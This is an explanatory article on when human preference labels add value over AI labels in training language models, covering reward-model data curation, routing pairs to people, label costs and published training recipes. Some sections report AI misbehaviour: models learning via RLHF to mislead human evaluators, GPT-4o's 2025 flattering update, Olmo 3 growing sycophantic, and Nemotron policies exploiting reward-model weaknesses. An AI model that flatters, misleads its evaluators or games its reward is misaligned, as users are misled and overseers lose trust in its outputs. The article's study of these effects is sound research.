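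$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here a_t is the token and s_t is everything before it. If the teacher gives a token a 40% chance and the student gives it 10%, the signal is log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes the token more likely. A 500-token answer provides 500 such signals. The student also learns from situations its own mistakes create, which rarely appear in the teacher's answers.

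This method needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, and it often requires both models to split text into tokens the same way. Preference labels require neither, since any judge that can read the answers can supply them.

The most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, so one option is to have it teach itself using extra information. Lambert's example is Cursor's coding model, Composer 2.5. A judge checked the model's work for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. The model then learned to write what it would have written with the hint, even without seeing the hint. This method still needs a judge that can recognise the mistakes.

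## Where do human labels still add something that AI labels lack?

Human labels add most when people take the time to check the answers they compare, and when they judge certain questions that AI judges handle badly, such as which of two research proposals is better. A fairly small set of careful labels can also guide an AI in labeling millions of other pairs. Quick human choices add much less, and they tend to reward answers that are long, flattering or confidently wrong. AI labels don't reliably avoid those faults either.

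### Pooling the two sources

Google trained a summarization model on human and AI labels pooled in one dataset, which is the obvious way to combine them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports that this model did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* describes a similar test with newer labels, using about 45,000 votes from Arena visitors and about 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash. Again, reward models trained on both sets predicted unseen preference labels no better than reward models trained on the human votes alone.

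The researchers then gave each training pair i a weight, w, so that the reward model minimised a weighted total:

$$\sum_i w_i \times \text{loss}_i$$

They calculated how a small change in each pair's weight would affect the finished model's errors on a small set of trusted labels, and lowered the weight of pairs that increased those errors. With these weights, the mixture beat human votes alone. Pooling had probably failed because the unhelpful AI labels counted as much as the helpful ones.

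In a test on mathematics, science and coding, the trusted labels were more useful for setting the weights than as extra training data. These labels came from qualified people or automatic checks. The researchers used 250 of the trusted pairs to set the weights and trained on the rest. This worked better than ordinary training on all the trusted pairs for every number of trusted pairs they tried, up to 6,796.

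### Sending selected pairs to people

Another approach is to decide in advance which pairs need human labels. Researchers at Ai2 did this in *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024). They built a dataset, MultiPref, by having both crowdworkers and GPT-4 label more than 10,000 pairs. They could then make many versions of it, each with human labels for some pairs and GPT-4's labels for the rest, and train a reward model on each.

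The results taught a simple statistical model to predict how good a given mixture would be. It is a quadratic regression, which has the general form:

$$\text{predicted score} = a + \sum_k b_k n_k + \sum_{k \le l} c_{kl}\, n_k n_l$$

Here n_k is the number of pairs with characteristic k, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers, that people labeled. The squared terms allow the benefit to shrink as people label more pairs of the same kind. After fitting the coefficients a, b and c, the researchers could score new mixtures without training a reward model on each, and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

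On MultiPref, using human labels for about 37% of the pairs and AI labels for the rest produced a better reward model than using human labels for all of them. The researchers found a similar pattern on three other datasets. Human labels helped most on pairs whose prompts raised moderate safety concerns or made moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple pairs may not need a human label, and that very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI.

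The method requires a dataset that both people and an AI have labeled, so it saves money only if the predictor also works on later data. The gains were also measured on RewardBench, which has become a doubtful measure of reward model quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that scores on seven newer tests did not consistently improve as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90.

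### Human checks for 26 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the largest attempt to get more from a limited amount of human work. The AI company Skywork gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after two stages of checking.

In the first stage, a language model noted each pair's type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and how to judge that particular pair. People then used and corrected these notes as they labeled a small set of pairs. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a model run any code. They could consult AI assistants, but had to make the final choice themselves.

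The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. Where it did badly, they looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data. The number they fetched, k, depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Each wrong prediction added eight similar pairs. A correct prediction added four if it was less confident (p = 0.6) and one if it was confident (p = 0.9). Several language models then labeled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

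The second stage needed no further human work. The researchers kept a pair's existing label if the reward model agreed with it, and otherwise used the language models to decide. They also trained a separate reward model on the human-checked labels alone and used it as a second filter.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the checking mattered by training reward models on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million pairs without checking them did not improve the model they had started with. With checking, scores kept rising as the dataset grew. About 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the total, were then enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

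Most of the benefit seems to have depended on people. In a smaller test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples gained 0.9 points over letting them judge without any. A further test compared three ways of collecting the human labels:

| What the annotators had | Average reward-model score | Gain |
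|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The language model's notes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Notes, search engines, AI assistants and the full rules | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The second row is close to how companies have usually collected preference labels. Its gain is too small to mean much, because the researchers used a different set of pairs for each method and those sets already differed by up to 0.6 points. Much of what the careful labels added must therefore have come from the notes, tools and rules, some of which relied on AI, so the 3.2 points don't measure the value of a person's unaided opinion.

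The finished reward models predicted people's preferences better than prompted AI judges did. On a test of real human preferences, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the answer people preferred 77.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o and 67.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both judges date from 2024, and the public training data may have included votes from users similar to those in the test, so the reward model's lead over a current judge could be smaller.

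### Knowing when to trust the person

A method that sends some pairs to people works only if it correctly identifies the pairs they will judge better than an AI would. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found this surprisingly difficult. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether a model was lying, whether an agent's plan was dangerous or whether a statement was true. Three raters voted on each question, and every question had a reliable reference answer.

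The raters were right 62.5% of the time and a Claude Sonnet model 65.3%, but they often made different mistakes. On 12.7% of the questions, the raters were right and the model was wrong. A perfect system, which always chose the correct source when there was one, would therefore have reached:

$$65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%$$

No real system came near this on average. The researchers tried choosing whichever source was more confident, choosing the person when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and using both confidence scores to predict which was right. They tested these rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

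The main obstacle was that confidence is a weak sign of being right. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Agreement among the three raters, used as the measure of their confidence, was higher for the correct answer 64% of the time. When a model is confident but wrong, its confidence doesn't reveal the error, so the cases where a person could help most are easy to miss.

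Giving people AI help made this worse. When raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A different method, in which Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them, had a similar effect. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the raters did better on questions the models had got right. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons were not a controlled experiment.

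This doesn't necessarily contradict the Skywork result. Skywork's annotators also had AI assistants, but they had to gather evidence by searching or running code, whereas Shi's raters mainly saw proposed answers. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on a model more sensibly when they saw search results without the model's verdict.

The tasks also differ from ordinary preference labeling because they have correct answers, and the researchers chose datasets on which models scored below 70%. Miranda's method only had to find a mixture that was good for training as a whole, and a reward model can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels. Anyone who expects to save money by routing should compare the result with the better of the two sources. Beating an all-human dataset is an easier test, because the AI alone may label better than the humans.

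The same study still gives a good reason to keep some human judgments. A second AI judge is cheaper than a person, but it repeats more of the first one's mistakes. Errors by people and by a model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for errors by Sonnet and Gemini.

### When people want different things

So far, "human preference" has meant the choice of a typical annotator. But people differ in what they want, and an AI judge may predict some groups' choices much better than others'. An assistant trained on the judge's labels would then serve the groups it predicts well better than the rest, even if the labels looked accurate on average.

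Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, asked whose labels a developer should buy in that situation. A small model reads a profile of each person and predicts which of two answers they would prefer. The developer can replace some of these predictions with real labels but can't afford to replace them all. The paper scores how well the training data represent person i as:

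$$U_i = 1 - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j\ \text{not bought}} (\hat{p}_{ij} - Y_{ij})^2$$

M is the number of comparisons for each person, p̂ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first answer, and Y is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. A bought label adds no error. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum if it is wrong, and a prediction of 0.5 adds 0.25 either way.

The developer doesn't know Y before buying the label, so the method uses three other language models to estimate it. If their average prediction is μ, the expected error is:

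$$s = \mu(1-\hat{p})^2 + (1-\mu)\hat{p}^2$$

Suppose the small model predicts 0.9. If the other models also average 0.9, the expected error is 0.09 and the label is probably not worth buying. If they average 0.5, the expected error rises to 0.41 and a label would be more useful. The method then adjusts this value for the person concerned, and can give more weight to people whose preferences the data represent poorly and to groups that are especially important to the application. An education company, for instance, might care most about students who want guided questions instead of short answers.

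Ding and colleagues proved that such weights can be necessary. In some cases there are enough labels to meet every group's needs, but every choice that maximises the average leaves one group without enough.

In experiments, the method selected 20% of the comparisons for paid labeling, giving extra weight to a chosen group and to poorly represented people. The resulting models closed 75% to 86% of the gap between models trained only on AI labels and models trained only on true labels. The benefit extended to people who weren't in the training data.

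These training runs used synthetic characters with invented preferences in place of people, so even the true labels were not human. Real people are less consistent, and a short profile may reveal less about them. The AI labels came from a 4-billion-parameter model, although the method also had larger models available to estimate its errors. Using those larger models as labelers might have closed some of the gap without any human labels. Real survey answers from four regions were used only to test which labels the method would buy.

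The case for asking people is still strong here, because even the most capable judge can't infer a preference that the available information doesn't reveal. Better models can reduce this problem by learning more from a profile, but they can't eliminate it.

### Experts, with and without an answer key

AI judges need more human help in some expert fields than in others. JudgeBench, one of the tests that Liu and colleagues used, contains difficult pairs of answers, one of which is objectively correct. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, chose the correct answer in all of the coding pairs and 87.5% of the mathematics pairs, but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 76.6% on the knowledge pairs. These 2025 results suggest that reasoning makes up for missing human labels mainly where a judge can work through the problem and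 check it.

Research proposals are harder to judge, because nobody can check whether a study was worth doing until someone has done it. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested AI judges on such proposals in *TASTE*, a benchmark unrelated to the graphic-design dataset of the same name. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 prompts, then recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. For each prompt, four of the researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

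At first, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgments that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. The final benchmark also required a gap of at least two points between the two proposals' scores. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers agreed with their labels an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

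Discussion helped partly because it caught simple errors. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Other disagreements were more substantial. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about what would work, and in 21% they valued importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

Labels like these take a lot of expert time. For every five prompts, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring and another 60 minutes in discussion. With four researchers per prompt, this comes to about 90 hours, or nearly an hour for each pair in the benchmark.

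AI judges did much worse than the researchers. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time at maximum effort. All the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so luck could explain the ranking of the models, but it is less likely to explain the gap between the models and the researchers.

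Part of the gap arose because the AI judges often considered how closely a proposal answered its prompt, even though they and the researchers had the same instructions to ignore this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall accuracy of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals came from the same prompt. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points across models. A developer could therefore fix some of these errors without new human labels, but would need expert labels to discover the problem.

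The labels are also limited because each one records the view of a single researcher from a small community, and all the proposals came from one model. Agreement with researchers also doesn't show that a proposal would have led to better research. *TastyBench* instead asked models to predict which papers would gather citations faster. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of research quality. *TasteVal* (2026) has people and AI systems design experiments under the same time and computing limits. It recruited 24 experienced researchers and paid each to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, which gives some idea of what a serious human comparison costs.

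### Length, flattery and confident mistakes

Ordinary human choices can also teach a model bad habits. The best documented is a taste for longer and more elaborate answers. A test called RM-Bench measures this by giving reward models a correct and an incorrect answer in different styles. Liu and colleagues report how often several models preferred the correct one:

| Reward model | Correct answer is more elaborate | Same style | Correct answer is plainer |
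|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

Nemotron, which Nvidia trained on human ratings, did slightly worse than chance when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Skywork's checked data greatly reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

AI labels have the same problem. In Google's experiment, training on them lengthened summaries about as much as training on human labels did. Much of the public data used to train open reward models also has AI labels, so people aren't the only source of the bias in the table.

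*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed Anthropic's human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's stated views. Both people and reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over one that corrected it. An AI judge trained on such choices can learn the same bias, but it is easier to instruct than a crowd of annotators. In the same paper, a reward model selected more truthful answers when its input included an explicit request for them.

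People also reward mistakes they can't detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, people approved the model's work more often, even though it wasn't correct more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. An AI judge that can run the programs would catch many of those errors, so AI labels have an advantage in fields where answers can be checked.

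The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update after three days. The following month, the company said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It didn't report how much each change contributed.

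OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI relied on for the release measured flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released the model.

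## What do developers still pay people to compare?

In published training recipes, developers now use human comparisons mostly for open-ended chat, where no program can tell which answer is better. Automatic checks supply most of the training signal for mathematics, coding and tool use. For chat, the chipmaker NVIDIA still collects new human preference data for its Nemotron models, while the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Olmo 3 on about 260,000 preference pairs without any human labels. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their mix of human and automated feedback.

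### Rewards that need no comparison

A checkable reward puts a program in the place of the reward model. For Olmo 3, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used software that tests whether a mathematical answer equals the reference answer. They ran the model's code against test cases, and checked with short functions whether an answer obeyed the constraints in its prompt. A correct answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The model answers each prompt several times, and training makes answer i more or less likely according to its advantage:

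$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the researchers dropped such groups.

A preference label covers only the two answers being compared, but a developer can pay once for a set of test cases and use it to grade every answer that later models write to the same problem.

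Rubrics extend this idea to requests without a single right answer. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written for one specific prompt, that an AI judge applies to an answer. In an example that Lambert reprints, a user wants five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Some of the ten criteria are nearly factual, such as whether there are exactly five artifacts and whether each comes from a different culture and period. Others still require taste, such as whether the language is engaging. Models often write the rubrics too, and people may then contribute only the instructions for writing them.

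*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists the tasks NVIDIA assembled for this kind of training:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 135,000 | Answer key |
| Competition mathematics | 121,000 | Answer key |
| Precise written instructions | 46,000 | Program |
| Competition coding | 22,000 | Test cases |
| Output in a set data format | 9,000 | Program |
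| Office and banking tools | about 1,700 | Final state of a database |
| Questions about long documents | 12,000 | AI judge |
| Subtle instructions over several turns | 3,000 | AI judge |

About 96% of these 350,000 tasks need no judge of any kind. The counts don't show how much each kind of task contributed to training, because NVIDIA removed tasks the model already solved every time and kept a fixed ratio of subjects in each batch.

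### NVIDIA: human labels for the chat reward model

Nemotron 3 Nano also went through RLHF. Its reward model was trained on NVIDIA's own HelpSteer3 dataset, part of a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes, and AI-generated safety data. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the HelpSteer sets are the largest recent public collections of human preferences for language models. Each HelpSteer3 example has a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer and a ranking from 1 to 6, where 1 means the first answer is far better and 6 means the second is.

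The reward model was itself a large reasoning model, which discussed the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before it predicted the three numbers. NVIDIA trained it with reinforcement learning, using this reward:

$$R = -10F - |p_1 - g_1| - |p_2 - g_2| - |p_r - g_r|$$

F is 1 if the output has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. The p's are the model's predictions for the two scores and the ranking, and the g's are the labels in the data. If the labeled scores are 4 and 2, and the model predicts 4 and 3 with the correct ranking, the reward is −1. The human labels therefore serve as an answer key, like reference solutions in mathematics.

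At each step of RLHF, Nemotron 3 Nano generated 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt, so the researchers arranged the answers in a circle and had the reward model compare each one only with the next. This reduced the number to 16 per prompt, or 2,048 per step. At Lambert's price of $1 to $10 or more per human label, paying people to make these comparisons would have cost at least $2,000 per step.

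NVIDIA kept this part of the training in later models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same preference data. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company added human preferences collected more recently, used the reward model throughout reinforcement learning, and finished with a stage of RLHF alone. It also trained this reward model to follow written principles, and used those principles to guide the assistant on subjects such as safety.

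*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller. NVIDIA responded with a larger reward model and more training data. It saved some work because it could change the principles between rounds of training without retraining the reward model.

Human preferences also influenced Ultra's demonstrations. For chat, another model wrote several answers to each prompt, and one of NVIDIA's reward models picked the best for Ultra to imitate. Counting only the labels used in RLHF would leave out this influence.

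The latest recipe, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much of the training still involves preferences. NVIDIA trained separate specialist models, called teachers, and distilled their skills into one student. The alignment teacher, which specialised in chat, learned mainly through RLHF, on a mixture that included newly collected preference data. Its reward model averaged each answer's scores across several rubrics, so the training used both rubrics and preference data.

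The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second. The first stage had 30 steps of 512 prompts and the second had 40 steps of 1,024, so the teacher's overall share was:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 30 \times 512 + 0.3 \times 40 \times 1024}{30 \times 512 + 40 \times 1024} \approx 27\%$$

That is a substantial share for a model that NVIDIA designed largely for coding, research and other work with tools. It shows where the student's training signal came from, but it is little evidence of whether the preference data had to come from people. Testing that would require running the same recipe again with AI labels instead of human ones. The published evaluation of Nemotron 3 Nano instead compares it with two other developers' models.

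### Ai2: a quarter of a million pairs without human labels

Ai2 had already relied on an AI judge for Tülu 3. For Olmo 3, it made 200,000 preference pairs for the Think models, which reason at length before answering, and 259,922 for the Instruct models, which answer directly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the Instruct set. In about 125,000 pairs, an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model automatically beats one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, following the size rule from the delta-learning experiments. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 are longer conversations.

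Ettinger and colleagues tested several sources of preference pairs on a 7-billion-parameter development model. They averaged scores across nine benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge rates chat responses.

| Preference pairs | Average score | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| AI-judged pairs from the previous Olmo | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| New pairs with a newer judge and newer models | 55.4 | 47.5 |
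| The same, with weak answers added and the worst one rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Size rule and AI judge combined | 60.4 | 49.8 |

Using a better judge and better answers did not improve results on average. The researchers suspect most answers had become so good that the preferred and rejected ones hardly differed. They fixed this by always including some answers from weak models and choosing the worst answer as the rejected one.

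Combining the two sources gave the best result, but about two-thirds of its 2.8-point lead over the size rule came from one benchmark, BigBenchHard, a collection of reasoning problems. The evidence that the two sources complement each other is therefore weaker than the average suggests.

None of these rows uses human labels, so the experiment can't show whether they would have helped, but it does raise the standard they would have to meet. A developer deciding whether to hire annotators today should compare a model trained on their labels with the last row, because almost any preference labels look valuable next to a model trained without any.

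The scores of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model show what each stage of training contributed:

| Benchmark | After demonstrations | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

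The preference pairs raised the chat score by 27.5 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 9.9. Reinforcement learning produced most of the gain on AIME, but the pairs also helped with mathematics, so their value wasn't limited to style.

The reinforcement learning stage used 171,950 prompts. About 71% were mathematics, coding or precise instruction tasks, where programs could check the answers. The other 29% were general chat, for which a Qwen3 model scored each answer from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. People still supplied part of the standard, because some of those references came from exam questions and answers written by experts.

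Staff at Ai2 also compared answers, but to choose between models rather than to produce training labels. The preference pairs were biased toward long answers, so the researchers limited the difference in length between the two answers in each chat pair to 100 tokens. This reduced the bias but lowered some benchmark scores. When staff tried the models in informal "vibe tests", they almost always preferred the one that gave shorter, more direct answers. Based on this small number of comparisons, Ai2 chose usability over the higher scores. It also used vibe tests when choosing the final version.

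Training on the pairs also made the model more sycophantic, which average scores don't show. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went along with users' mistaken or unsupported views more than twice as often after the preference stage, and that later reinforcement learning didn't undo this.

Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to less of this sycophancy than training only on the size-rule pairs, so the judge's choices added something that model size couldn't. Human labels might not have solved the problem, since annotators also tend to reward agreement.

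### What the largest laboratories disclose

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documents on six model families from five companies for details of who labeled the data, how they labeled it, and how much data there was. The early papers give many of these details, but the later ones give very few. The table combines the review's findings on three of the companies with information from the two open recipes and Anthropic's 2026 system cards.

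| Developer | Comparisons by people | What is public about the amount |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Yes, for the chat reward model | Some of the datasets, and the alignment teacher's share of prompts |
| Ai2 | None in the Olmo 3 preference pairs | All the pairs |
| Anthropic | Yes, workers select preferred outputs | About 160,000 pairs from 2022, nothing comparable since |
| OpenAI | Yes for GPT-4, no details for GPT-5 | Figures for InstructGPT only |
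| Google | Yes for Gemini 1 and 1.5 | No figures |

Closed developers use AI feedback too. OpenAI mixed some AI-generated comparisons about invented facts into GPT-4's reward-model data, and Anthropic has Claude rank answers according to its constitution. Chalkidis warns that by not disclosing how they collect human feedback, companies may also hide the workers who do the labeling.

### What a comparison costs

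In Lambert's example, a contract of about $500,000 runs for six weeks, with a new batch of labels each week. Buyer and seller use the first weeks to settle the instructions, and by the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model.

At $1 to $10 per label, $500,000 buys between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons before any are thrown out. At those rates, the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million.

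These prices help explain Ai2's choice. Human labels for the 259,922 Instruct pairs would have cost roughly $260,000 to $2.6 million. At the top of that range, labels for this one stage would have cost almost as much as all the computing needed to train the 32-billion-parameter Think model from start to finish, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate would cost $2.75 million at market rates. AI labels at less than a cent each would have cost under $2,600, and the size rule needs no labeling.

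Human labels could have improved Olmo 3 and still been a poor use of a research institute's budget, so Ai2's decision to do without them doesn't show that they were worthless. A company with hundreds of millions of users might reasonably pay the same for a much smaller improvement.

### Paying experts to write tasks

Developers now spend much of their human-data budget on things other than comparisons. Lambert writes that the other main uses of human data today are prompts for training and tasks at the limit of what models can do. An expert can write such a task, along with the files it needs and a way to grade the result, without having to choose between two answers.

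Surge AI, whose workers compared answers for Anthropic in 2022, now also builds these tasks. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained NVIDIA's model on five of Surge's datasets, one at a time. The datasets covered software engineering, instructions with complex constraints, long tasks with tools, professional charts, and business documents. Scores rose on all twelve main benchmarks, by 4.5 to 13.8 points. The score rose from 86.9% to 92.1% on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering test, and from 10.4% to 24.2% on GDP.pdf, a test of document work.

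Surge sells such data and built four of the twelve benchmarks, so it had an interest in the outcome. The experiment compares each model before and after training, so it shows that practice on these tasks helped, but not whether tasks written by another model would have helped as much. Still, buyers of preference comparisons usually get less evidence than this.

NVIDIA bought similar work from AfterQuery, a data company, to train Nemotron 3 Ultra's teacher model for office tasks. AfterQuery supplied assignments that require finished products such as spreadsheets and reports. A strong model attempted each assignment several times, and the teacher learned from those attempts.

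### Why spending is weak evidence of value

A laboratory's total spending on human data would cover comparisons, expert-written tasks, rubrics and the testing of finished models, so it could rise even as the number of preference labels fell. Revenue figures for the companies that sell the data are ambiguous for the same reason. Lambert notes that Arena reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within roughly eight months of launching a service that compares models for businesses. This shows strong demand for human preferences, but mainly for evaluating models. The same votes can also be used in training, as they were at NVIDIA.

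Even an exact figure for comparisons would only show what buyers expected the labels to be worth, because they commit to a contract before they know whether the data will help. Buyers have to book popular subjects such as coding and mathematics weeks ahead, and a team whose model isn't ready may have to keep collecting labels on answers it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model.

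Companies may also buy labels because their rivals do. Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well. The laboratories may know something the studies miss, since published experiments rarely test the fine control over tone and personality that a commercial product needs. Lambert says nobody has studied whether human data provides that control. The laboratories could also still be buying labels out of habit, because the labels worked in 2022.

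Buyers are well placed to test whether human labels improve a model more than AI labels do. A team that checks in the fifth week whether a new batch of human labels has improved its model could also train a second copy on AI labels for the same prompts and have people compare the two. Skywork published a test of this general kind for its reward models, but the largest buyers of human comparisons haven't released one for their assistants.
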